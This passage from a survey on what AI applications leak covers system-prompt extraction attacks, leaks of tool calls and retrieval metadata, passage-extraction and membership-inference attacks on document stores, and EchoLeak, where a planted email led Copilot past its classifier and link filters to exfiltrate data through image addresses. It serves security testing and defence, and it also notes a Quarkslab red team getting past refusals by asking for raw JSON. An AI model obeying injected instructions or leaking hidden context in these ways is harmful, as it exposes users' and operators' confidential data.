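About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had instructions against disclosure in their prompts. This alone doesn't show whether such instructions help, because nobody could see the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. But even if all 136 had such an instruction, 80% of the applications with one would still have leaked. The true figure can only be the same or higher, provided the leaks are genuine.

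### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason that instructions against disclosure fail so often in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. At every step, the model gives each earlier token a score. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which produces positive weights that add up to one. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to what comes next.

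The researchers combined 10 system prompts with 100 instructions against disclosure and 200 attacks, which made 200,000 test cases for each of three open models. For each case they calculated what they call the defence attention ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention from the model's output to the tokens of the instruction against disclosure, and A_adv is the same average for the attacker's query. A ratio of 0.5 means the instruction and the query receive equal attention per token. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift.

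They then traced where the gap arises. The model's internal representations of the two pieces of text showed almost no difference in size. A clear gap first appeared in the scores, which the researchers put down to the query's closer resemblance in meaning to the reply that the model is about to write. Softmax then widened the gap. Most scores are negative and count for little after softmax, so they approximate the ratio of total attention from the remaining scores alone:

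P_adv / P_def ≈ (n_adv · ρ_adv) / (n_def · ρ_def) · e^(μ_adv − μ_def)

Here n is the number of tokens in each piece of text, ρ is the share of them with scores of zero or more, and μ is the average of those scores.

The measured values give the query only a modest advantage in attention, though the formula is meant to explain how a small advantage becomes decisive. On Llama 2, the average scores were 0.335 for the query and 0.242 for the instruction, so the exponential term is about 1.10. The query also had 1.11 times the instruction's share of non-negative scores. Multiplying the two gives a query token about 1.2 times the attention of an instruction token. The same calculation gives 1.2 for Llama 3.1 and 1.6 for Mistral. The formula and the averages don't establish the explanation, but it may still be right, because averages can hide a few very high scores that softmax would magnify much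 more.

Low attention to the instruction could be an effect of the leak rather than its cause, since a model that is about to comply with a request would be expected to attend to that request. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones cannot settle this, even at the first token, because the model may already be going to comply by then.

The closest thing to a causal test is a defence by Yang and colleagues that adds a few trained vectors after the instruction. The training aims both to draw attention back to the instruction and to produce a set refusal. When they left out the attention part of the training, Llama 3.1 leaked more. Untrained random vectors had almost no effect. This suggests that attention plays some part, but training the vectors to shift attention may also change other things in the model, and leaving out the refusal part weakened the defence even more. A better test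 would directly change the attention weights and nothing else.

All three models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and one dates from 2023. It is unknown whether the large models behind commercial applications leak their system prompts for the same reason.

### An agent that chooses its own questions

The attackers in Yang and colleagues' study worked from a fixed list of queries. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used a code agent, a language model that can write and run programs, and let it decide what to try next. The idea came from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, then running on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code disclosed its system prompt as soon as the researchers asked. Its subagents, which handle parts of a task, refused at first, but they disclosed theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to try an extraction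 strategy on them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

Their system, JustAsk, has 28 techniques to choose from. Half take a single message, such as claiming authority or asking the model to reflect on the guidelines that shape its behaviour, and half take several. The researchers wrote all 28 by hand, so although they call the system "self-evolving", it doesn't invent techniques. What it learns is which one to use next, by ranking each technique with a standard formula:

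score = r + √2 · √(ln N / n)

Here r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term raises the score of techniques the agent has rarely tried. Taken literally, the formula gives an untried technique an infinite score, and the agent has only 20 attempts per model, too few to try all 28 techniques even once. The agent also reasons about the target before choosing a technique, and that reasoning presumably strongly influences the choice.

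In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, and they report success with all of them. Twelve were closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 23 had openly available weights, and six had been fine-tuned by others. For 33 models, a single message asking the model to reflect on itself was enough. The other eight, chiefly OpenAI's GPT models, took a longer conversation. Closed models took 4.8 turns on average, and the fine-tuned ones took 1.3.

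The researchers didn't know the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful when different attempts produced similar text, with an average similarity of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the same. If they had required 0.8, the success rate would have been 73%, and at 0.85 it would have been 46%. They graded 68% of the extracted prompts as weak, containing little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. Another 29% had specific rules. Only one model, xAI's Grok, produced actual prompt text, and xAI had already published Grok's system prompt.

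Some of the 41 models may not have had a system prompt. When a program calls a model through an API, the caller normally supplies the system prompt, and the company may or may not add hidden text. A model with no system prompt can still describe itself fluently from its training. This would explain why 11 of the 41 named the wrong developer. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on which technique the agent used, which would be unlikely if it were repeating a real prompt.

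The tests against known prompts are more informative, though less dramatic. Zheng and colleagues gave four models the same 1,168-token prompt and allowed each attack three attempts. On GPT-4o, the hardest target, JustAsk's best result scored 0.727 for similarity to the real prompt, compared with 0.701 for Raccoon, an existing catalogue of handwritten attacks. Raccoon did much better on DeepSeek V3, scoring 0.950 to JustAsk's 0.752. It also did better on Gemini Flash, and the two were about equal on Claude Sonnet 4.

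JustAsk does better with more attempts. With three attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 it scored 0.756, below the 0.801 the agent got by simply asking. With five it reached 0.867, and with ten 0.889, while simply asking never improved. On five working products, including Cursor and GitHub's Copilot, it averaged 0.703 against Raccoon's 0.606. So adaptive attacks have an advantage, mostly against targets that resist the obvious approach, but the headline result of 41 out of 41 is weak evidence of how much of a real prompt an attacker would get.

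Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were current models in January 2026. All three companies have since released successors, so these results also no longer describe current models.

### Long prompts and hidden output

Li and colleagues found that hiding a model's reasoning and tool calls weakens extraction attacks. They also argued that earlier attacks had mostly targeted short prompts, whereas a modern agent may have thousands of tokens of instructions.

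To test this, they collected 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000, and ran an existing attack on a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The extracted text matched the real prompt less closely as the level rose. This decline can't be attributed to length alone, because the higher levels also had more structure, and the fourth added decoys and reminders not to disclose anything. Some of the commercial prompts came from public collections of leaked prompts, so somebody had already extracted them from the original product.

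Li and colleagues' own attack, ExtraHerO, tries to extract a long prompt piece by piece. It starts with a template of what such prompts usually contain, such as a role, a list of tools and an output format. It gets a rough outline of the prompt, then works on one part at a time, basing each question on what it has already recovered. After each reply, a second model compares the result with the template and suggests what is still missing. The attack stops when replies add nothing new, and restarts with a different approach when they seem made up.

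The prompts ExtraHerO extracted from the chatbot scored 75.1 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the real ones, 12.5 points more than the best earlier attack. They contained 31% of the real prompts' key terms, compared with 20% for the best rival. The extra text made little difference when the researchers ran a copy of the chatbot on the extracted prompts, as its answers were only 2.3% closer to the original's than with the next best attack.

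The agents were harder to attack. Li and colleagues tested six that operate a phone, a web browser or a desktop computer, again using GPT-4o. They placed the attack text on a web page that the agent read from the screen, and the agent could leak its prompt only through what it typed. Most earlier attacks recovered none of the key terms. ExtraHerO recovered 77% from MobileAgent, 17% to 35% from four others, and 4% from SeeAct, whose tool descriptions are very long. Copies of the agents running on prompts extracted by ExtraHerO behaved an average of 34.3% more like the originals than copies using prompts from the best earlier attack.

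Li and colleagues also measured whether a stolen prompt helps with a further attack, in which the attacker tries to make the chatbot print a chosen sentence. The success rate rose from 13% without an extracted prompt to 77% with one extracted by ExtraHerO. However, the attacker also changed the wording when using an extracted prompt, asking the chatbot to acknowledge that it had received some text instead of telling it to ignore its instructions. The new wording probably caused a good part of the increase, since even the reconstruction that contained only 0.3% of the key terms raised the success rate to 41%.

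A plain instruction against disclosure also gave some protection in the study. With it, ExtraHerO recovered 15% of key terms instead of 50%. However, the attack was not designed to get past such an instruction, and an attacker who knew about it would adapt.

These results all come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. The models in Serpa and colleagues' catalogue are much more recent, and most of them still revealed a 16-character code. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues measured how much of a long prompt comes out on average, while an attacker looking for an API key needs only the line that contains it.

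## What do tool calls, retrieved documents and links reveal?

An application's system prompt is usually the same for every user, but the rest of the hidden context changes with each request and can contain other people's data.

### Labels, scores and arguments

Before an assistant can search a document, the application usually cuts it into passages and computes an embedding for each one. It stores other details with the embedding, often the file name, author and access label. The documentation for LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, calls these details "associated metadata". The search then adds a relevance score to rank the passages by how well they match the question.

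Suppose a member of the health insurer asks why a claim is taking so long. The assistant replies with two polite sentences, but the records behind them might include these invented entries:

| Field | Example | What the member learns without reading the document |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Northgate Clinic overbilling v4 | The insurer suspects a particular clinic and keeps revising the file |
| Author | R. Osei, Special Investigations | Who is working on the case, and whose name to use on the phone |
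| Relevance score | 0.83 | How close the question came to the document's subject |
| Access label | Staff only | The document is sensitive, and the search ignored the restriction |
| Function name | get_fraud_flag | The insurer marks some claims as possible fraud |
| Arguments | claim 20718, include notes: yes | How the insurer refers to a claim, and that staff write notes on claims |

The relevance score is the least obvious leak here. Many systems calculate it as the cosine similarity between the question's embedding, q, and the passage's embedding, d:

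sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score approaches 1 as the two texts get closer in meaning. A member who can see the score can test guesses about a document the insurer won't let them read. If a question about Northgate Clinic and overbilling scores 0.83, and the same question about another clinic scores 0.61, Northgate is probably the clinic in the file. The member can then try dates, treatments and names. The score also depends on how the member words the question, so this is a noisier version of the search for the bank's transaction limit.

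An access label protects a document only if the software checks it before returning a passage. Even deleting the document may not keep its contents private. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, cites a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. This can happen when the search index keeps its own copy of the text after the file is deleted.

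A tool call consists of a function name and arguments. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) shows both in a small demonstration with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model listed its tools, including one named read_secret. When the user asked for it, the model produced a call to that function with the argument the user supplied.

A model writes the arguments of its tool calls and can put anything from its context into them. The security company Praetorian examined an assistant that could fill in forms for a user but couldn't write its own replies in the chat, probably to prevent leaks. The testers realised that the form fields were now "the only channel through which the LLM could produce arbitrary output", and considered having the model write its system prompt into one. If anyone outside the system can see the effects of a tool call, its arguments are an output channel to test.

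### 129 failures and a change of format

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a real support assistant that disclosed most of these things at once. The security company Quarkslab was testing the assistant for a client in a red team exercise, in which testers act as attackers with the client's permission.

Before the model leaked anything, the testers noticed that the assistant's answers carried identifiers beginning with "lc_run--", a prefix that LangChain gives to its runs. From this they could tell which framework the developers had used and what kinds of parts to expect, such as tools, a document search and several cooperating agents.

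The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant, in some form, to say something about itself, and all failed. The testers slipped such questions into legitimate ones, disguised them, gave the assistant roles to play, and tried standard prompt-extraction tricks. They also invented debugging traces and tool results for the assistant to continue.

Then they stopped asking about the assistant and specified a format for its answers instead. They wanted raw JSON, a format in which programs exchange data as named fields. Attempt 130 failed, but attempt 131 got something back. Over more than two hundred attempts in all, the testers obtained:

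- the router, which decides which agent handles a request, and the agents behind it
- the tools and their arguments
- the output of the safety classifier
- retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures written for support staff.

They never got the system prompt.

The testers used PyRIT, an open-source tool, to send and repeat their prompts. They replayed the promising ones by hand in fresh sessions until they could reproduce the result reliably. After that, a small script was enough to collect the contents of the document store one subject at a time.

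El Yadini's explanation is that a guardrail in the system prompt "reads the question, not the answer". This is a simplification, because the system prompt stays in the context while the model writes and can influence the answer too. But an instruction to refuse questions about the assistant doesn't apply when a customer asks about their own claim. To answer, the model has to read the whole claim record. It gives only the status and date when it replies in prose, but is likely to copy every field when it replies with raw JSON.

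The refusals only affected what the model wrote, and the surrounding software seems to have passed all of that text on to the customer. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix.

This may also be why the system prompt stayed secret. Sahu and colleagues got models to disclose their system prompts, but they still had to request them, formatted as a configuration file. The Quarkslab testers succeeded by asking for things the assistant was supposed to look up.

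For confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a laboratory copy instead of the customer's system. The two are easy to mix up:

| | Real engagement | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| System | A customer's support assistant, in the environment used for testing before release | The member portal of MediFail Health, a fictional insurer, built with Claude Code |
| Model | Unknown to the testers | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini |
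| Parts | A router, agents, tools and a safety classifier | A router, five agents, four tools and a safety classifier |
| Documents | Internal procedures for support staff | Four invented procedures |
| What it is evidence for | The failed attempts and the kinds of information that leaked | How the leak works |

El Yadini built the laboratory's software to return the model's output unchanged. The demonstration therefore shows that this flaw is enough to cause the leak, but not whether the customer's system had exactly the same flaw or how often the attack would succeed elsewhere.

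As with the prompts that Zheng and colleagues extracted, the model could have invented some of the fields, even ones that were the same each time. Researchers in a laboratory can check the reply against the real record. A tester working for a client should ask for the application's logs to make the same check.

### Extracting passages

A search returns only a few passages at a time, so an attacker who wants the whole store has to keep asking about new subjects. Each request has to make the search return passages the attacker hasn't seen and make the model repeat them.

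Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, concentrate on the first job. Their attack combines a question that an ordinary user might ask with a command to reveal the context. It collects keywords from each reply and groups them to estimate which subjects the store covers, while lowering the weight of subjects it has already visited often. A second language model then drafts several possible next questions, which the attack ranks by

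score = w · (1 − J)

Here w is the estimated weight of the question's topics in the store. J is the question's greatest overlap with any earlier one, measured as the number of topics they share divided by the number that appear in either. A question about a large subject that no earlier question covered gets the highest score.

Lyu and colleagues built their test applications with LangChain, and each search returned three passages. They gave every attack 250 queries. On a collection of medical consultations, with Llama 2 7B as the model, ALDEN extracted 574 different passages. The best existing attack, from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), extracted 445. Two older attacks kept getting the same text back, so the 650 and 1,039 passages they recovered included only 103 and 277 different ones. On a collection of company emails, 86.4% of ALDEN's queries leaked at least one piece of personal information,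 such as a phone number.

These counts are better for comparing attacks than for judging how much of a store was extracted. With three passages per search, 250 queries can return at most 750 passages, so the total of 1,039 must refer to smaller units or include repeats. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, although the ranking was the same with two larger models. Lyu and colleagues show a redacted reply from what they describe as a real clinic's assistant. Someone asking about a root canal received another patient's name, diagnosis and insurer.

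A comparison by Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, suggests that spreading the queries out matters more than sophistication. They ran six attacks on four collections and measured what share of the retrieved passages were new:

coverage = different target passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

Random text written by a language model scored 11.7%, and the best attack, DGEA, scored 60.9%. But a much cruder attack, which aimed its queries at the embeddings of random sentences from another collection of text, scored 56.9%. When Qi and colleagues changed all six attacks so that each new query also had to differ from the earlier ones, the crude attack scored 71.8% and DGEA scored 67.2%. DGEA works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the target.

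This measure counts what the search found, but the attacker still has to get the model to repeat it. Most of the six attacks do so with an explicit command, which a filter can recognise. The exception, IKEA, asks only natural-sounding questions, and a filter that looked for suspicious requests was ineffective against it. IKEA's coverage was only 24.5%, and it got paraphrases instead of the original wording, though a paraphrase is usually enough to reveal a diagnosis or a price.

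*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026) describes an attack that extracts half of a document store with up to 6.77 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. It changes a query's tokens with an algorithm instead of using another language model to write new queries. Coşğun also tested it on five systems with active defences, and it was the best attack on four of them, with extraction rates between 50.7% and 96.3%.

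### Testing whether a document is in the store

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether it is also in the store. Suppose the clinic in the insurer's file has an internal billing spreadsheet it has never sent to anyone. If the insurer's assistant can answer questions that only the spreadsheet would answer, the clinic, which already knows what the spreadsheet contains, learns that a whistleblower at the clinic has passed it on.

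An attacker could simply ask whether the document is there, but a filter can easily spot such a question. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a language model write 30 ordinary yes/no questions about each document, along with a short description to help the search find it. They then scored the assistant's answers:

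S = (c − λu) / n

Here n is the number of questions, c is the number the assistant answered correctly, and u is the number for which it said it didn't know. The score includes the penalty λ because an assistant without the document often says it can't answer. A high score suggests the store contains the document.

The researchers tested 1,000 documents that were in the store and 1,000 that weren't, from each of three scientific and medical collections. With Microsoft's Phi-4 model and the NFCorpus collection, the attack identified 89.7% of the documents in the store at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The best earlier attack, which hides words in the document and asks the assistant to fill them in, identified 26.5%. With Llama 3.1 and a collection of papers about COVID-19, however, the new attack identified 29.2% and the older one 47.8%.

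The attacks differed more in how easily a filter could detect their queries. A classifier built on GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of the new attack's questions and 92.8% of the fill-in-the-word ones. Testing a document cost less than two cents.

Yes/no questions are easy to guess, so Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, turned the questions into an exam. They had a language model write 28 questions per document about details that are hard to guess, such as dates, thresholds and exact definitions. The exam mixes four kinds of question, and the score is a weighted sum of the proportion correct for each:

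S = 100 · (0.312 · blanks + 0.214 · single choice + 0.300 · multiple choice + 0.174 · true/false)

A document counts as present if it scores at least 62.2. Guan and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold beforehand on separate data. Their main experiment again used 1,000 documents in the store and 1,000 outside it for each of three collections. They used four models and compared E-MIA with three earlier attacks, including the one by Naseh and colleagues. E-MIA classified at least 97.7% of documents correctly in every combination of collection and model. At a setting that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of absent documents, it found between 81.7% and 99.8% of those present. In the combination where it found 81.7%, the best earlier attack found 31.4%.

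Half the documents in these experiments were in the store, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 documents and the store has 10 of them. At E-MIA's worst rate, the attacker would find about 8 of the 10, along with about 5 false alarms. The best baseline would find 3, with the same 5 false alarms. The attack would greatly narrow the search, but the attacker couldn't be sure about any one document.

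Real document stores also tend to contain several versions of the same contract or handbook. Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates before testing, but an attacker might not be able to tell which of four drafts of a contract was in the store. Published papers cause a different problem, because the model may already know their contents. Naseh and colleagues found that models could often answer the questions without the document. That should happen less with a company's private files, which matter most, so the attack may work better on them.

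A tester can check for this leak by asking the same exam questions with the document in the store and again after removing it. A large difference in the scores means an outsider who has the document could find out whether the operator has it.

### When an answer fetches an image

Chat windows usually format the model's text, and many load any images in it without asking the reader. An image's web address can carry data, just as the address of a search results page contains the words you searched for. If the model writes an image address that points to an attacker's server and ends with a secret, the window sends the secret to that server when it tries to load the picture, and the reader may see only a broken image.

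In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email or a web page that the assistant will later read. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant to do this.

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711), and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it worked. An outsider sends an employee an email whose instructions look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about their work, its search pulls the email into the context along with internal documents. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details from those documents into the address of an image. The chat window then fetches the image without the employee having to click anything.

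Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for malicious instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the window could load images only from approved servers. The researchers worded the email so that the classifier missed it, and wrote the links in a form the filter didn't recognise. One approved server belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched pages from elsewhere, so it passed the request on to the attacker.

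Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and the two companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft still rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

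EchoLeak does not seem to be the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of a working AI product, although Reddy and Gujral call it that. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack too, an email made Copilot search the inbox. Copilot then put what it found into a link, using invisible characters. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

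Chat windows can act on code as well as links and images. In another engagement, testers at Quarkslab got a medical assistant to include web code in its answer, and the browser ran it. This happened only in their own conversation, where it harmed nobody, so they looked for other flaws that would let them plant the code in someone else's conversation.

Companies are still fixing such flaws. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a web page with encrypted instructions could make xAI's Grok send a user's personal data to an attacker's address. A researcher had told xAI about the flaw in June, but the attack still worked when the report came out. The same week, another attack extracted a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without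 User Interaction* (2026) described a since-patched flaw in ChatGPT's web page previews that leaked chat data even when the user had turned on Lockdown Mode, which adds restrictions.

A tester can look for this leak by planting a canary in the hidden context and recording every address that the chat window contacts while it displays an answer. But the request that leaks the data doesn't always come from the user's computer. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent search the user's inbox and visit an attacker's address with the results attached. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's network logs could not show the request. To catch such a leak, the tester also needs a record of the requests that leave the operator's servers.

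## What do page code, error messages and debugging data reveal?

A browser usually displays only part of what a server sends it, but anyone using the browser can read the rest with the developer tools built into the major browsers. They don't need to prompt the AI model to do this, so its refusals can't prevent it.

### Displayed and transmitted data

When a member of the health insurer opens the chat page, the server sends the page source, which contains the text and layout, and the scripts that run the chat window. When the member asks about a claim, the server sends further responses. Many assistants stream these as a series of events, such as "search started", "tool called", "tool result", and then the answer a few words at a time. The scripts display only the answer, but the browser receives every event.

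| What the device receives | What it is for | What it might give away (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Page source | Text and layout of the page | A note telling the assistant how to handle complaints |
| Scripts | Running the chat window | The system prompt, if the script adds it to each question |
| Source map | Linking packaged scripts to the developers' original files | Comments about an unreleased feature |
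| Streamed events | Reporting progress | The full claim record, including the staff note |
| Response headers | Technical details for the browser | The name of the internal server that answered |
| Logs on the device | Helping developers find faults | A copy of every request and reply |

Developers often judge what their application discloses by looking at the screen. In the formula y = f(LLM(x | θ)), this means they test the wrong f, one that includes the filtering done by the page's script. If the server sends the whole claim record and the script displays only the date, the member still receives the whole record.

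Streaming can also expose text that a safety filter later removes. Some applications display an answer while the model is writing it, then check the finished text and replace it with an apology if it contains something confidential. By then the browser has already received the original, so a tester should save the whole stream as well as the final screen.

The basic test is to record everything the device receives, remove what the screen displays, and add the rest to the table of channels. Canaries make this quicker. The tester can plant a different value in each of the system prompt, a tool description and a staff note, then search the recording to see which values reached the device.

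### WhatsApp's instructions to its support chatbot

In October 2026 Redact, a company that sells software for deleting people's old posts and messages, found instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the source of WhatsApp's public help pages. Its founder describes the findings in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). Redact noticed the first instructions on 8 October and then read all 545 pages that the help centre links to. Across 80 of them, it found 102 blocks of text that browsers received but didn't display.

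Most were harmless. Some clarified words that people confuse, and one prohibited the chatbot from suggesting that a user enter a false age.

WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. On its help page, WhatsApp tells anyone who has lost their phone or number that it generally deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. Hidden text below this repeated the waiting periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also told the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone with an active number.

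The other block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. The chatbot then had to avoid citing WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, or discussing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". Instead, it had to refer the user to a qualified legal professional.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug that had since been fixed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that the blocks disappeared after WIRED contacted the company. Redact still saw the two main blocks late on 15 October, but all 102 were gone by the early hours of 18 October.

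The Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages, still has a 9 October copy of the account deletion page that includes the instructions. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, reports that WIRED's journalists confirmed the instructions were in archived copies from that date.

WhatsApp hasn't explained the bug in detail. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, notes that the text sat near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" (LLM stands for large language model). The name suggests that WhatsApp kept the public help text and the chatbot's instructions in one document, and its software failed to remove the instructions before sending the page to the public.

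This clearly fit the definition of unintended disclosure, because WhatsApp wrote the instructions for its chatbot and not for users. Nobody had to question the chatbot to get them, so there is no risk that a model made up the wording, as it can when someone extracts a prompt by questioning it.

The page source doesn't show how the chatbot behaved, though. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) notes that Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers.

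WhatsApp's spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. Cornelißen accepts this reasoning for lawsuits but objects that telling someone a regulator exists isn't legal advice. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and explains that users can complain to it. The objection seems right, and it explains why the leak embarrassed WhatsApp even though it contained no password or personal data.

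Redact says the server also sent the hidden blocks to Google's and Bing's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. Another company's AI assistant might have received them too if it fetched the account deletion page. Unless it discarded text that browsers hide, it could have followed WhatsApp's instructions as if they were its own and left out the regulator when advising a user. That would be an accidental prompt injection, though there is no report that it happened.

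### Claude Code's source map

The WhatsApp instructions reached people's browsers as part of a web page. Installed software can also contain hidden material, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. This coding assistant runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's models. Developers can install it from npm, a public registry of software packages.

Anthropic writes Claude Code in the programming language TypeScript. Before a release, a tool called a bundler packs the source files into a form that a computer can run but a person would struggle to read. A source map records which line of which original file each piece of packed code came from. Developers use it for debugging, for example to trace an error at position 80,000 of a packed file to the original line that caused it. A source map can also include the full text of the original files.

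On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced that the npm package contained such a map, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). TechSpot (2026) traces the exposure to version 2.1.88, whose 59.8-megabyte map let people reconstruct roughly 512,000 lines of code. Accounts differ on where the code was stored. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* mentions an online storage bucket thought to hold some 1,900 TypeScript files, so the map may have pointed to the files instead of containing them.

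Copies appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within hours. Anthropic soon removed the package from npm, but developers had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

The leak exposed the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and restricts what it can do. It did not expose the weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the code contained further evidence of an unreleased model internally named Capybara. Readers also found what appeared to be unreleased features called Kairos and autoDream. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that seems to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration.

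Anthropic said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process that the team should have automated better. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this.

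Anthropic's statement is fair in that nobody broke in, but competitors could still read the code. This was the second such leak, after an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in February 2025. A check that unpacks the finished package and blocks the release if it finds a source map would have caught the mistake, whichever step had gone wrong.

The harm from the leak is harder to judge. Paz worried that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces could help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. But anyone who had installed Claude Code already had the packed version. A bundler can shorten function names and delete comments, but it can't reword the instructions the program sends to a model, so any prompts stored in the package were readable without the map. An earlier version had also recited its system prompt when Zheng and colleagues asked for it. The main new information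 was the code's structure and the developers' own names for its parts, and the leak gave researchers a way to check prompts extracted from the product.

### One error message, field by field

Developers often switch on a debug mode while building an application so that a failure produces a detailed report. In an AI application, the hidden context is the most useful thing to include in that report. If the developers forget to switch debug mode off, customers get the report too.

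Suppose a member of the insurer asks a question and the model's API rejects the request because the context is too long. The chat window displays "Error", but the network response contains these fields, all of them invented:

| Field | Value | What the member learns |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Input of 131,900 tokens exceeds limit of 131,072 | The hidden context is very long, since the member typed only 30 tokens |
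| Model | claims-assistant-tuned-august | The insurer has customised a model, and when |
| File | /srv/agents/fraud_review.py, line 212 | A fraud-review program is handling the claim |
| Address | claims-db.internal/20718?notes=all | The name of an internal server, and how to request staff notes |
| Key | The insurer's API key for the model | How to use the model at the insurer's expense |
| Input | "Claims above $2,000 go to a human reviewer..." | The rule in the system prompt |
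| Previous request | Member 5512, fertility treatment | Another member's private business |
| Reference | c41f-77e0 | Nothing, if the software chose it at random |

The safe version is "Something went wrong on our side. Please try again, or contact us and quote c41f-77e0." The reference should be random, unlike the insurer's claim numbers. Under that reference, the server can keep a restricted log of the details developers need. The key shouldn't be in the log either, and the insurer has to cancel it because someone may already have copied it.

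Even this version discloses something, because the member can still see whether an error occurred. Let L be the most tokens the model accepts, h the length of the hidden context and m the length of the member's message. The request fails when

h + m > L

The member can calculate the length of the hidden context, h, by padding the message with filler to find the smallest message length, m, that fails. Then h = L + 1 − m, where L is the limit of 2^17 tokens. Halving the range of possible lengths with each try finds m in at most 17 tries. This assumes that the hidden context stays the same length, but retrieval may add different passages each time. The insurer can prevent the attack by rejecting messages over a modest length before adding anything to them.

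Other parts of a response can still reveal what a safely worded error message hides. Suppose the insurer changes its claim lookup to display "We can't show that claim" both for unused numbers and for other members' claims. Web servers send a numeric status code with every response, by convention 404 for something that doesn't exist and 403 for something the user may not see. If the developers changed the message but not the codes, any member can still tell from the code whether a claim exists.

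An error can also reach the user through the model. When a tool fails, the application often adds the error text to the model's context so the model can correct its request and try again. The model may then tell the member that it couldn't reach claims-db.internal. Developers have a good reason to give the model detailed errors, because it can't work out what to change from "something went wrong". They can compromise by writing a short error for the model, such as "the claim number must have five digits", without server names or file paths.

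### Are these just ordinary web flaws?

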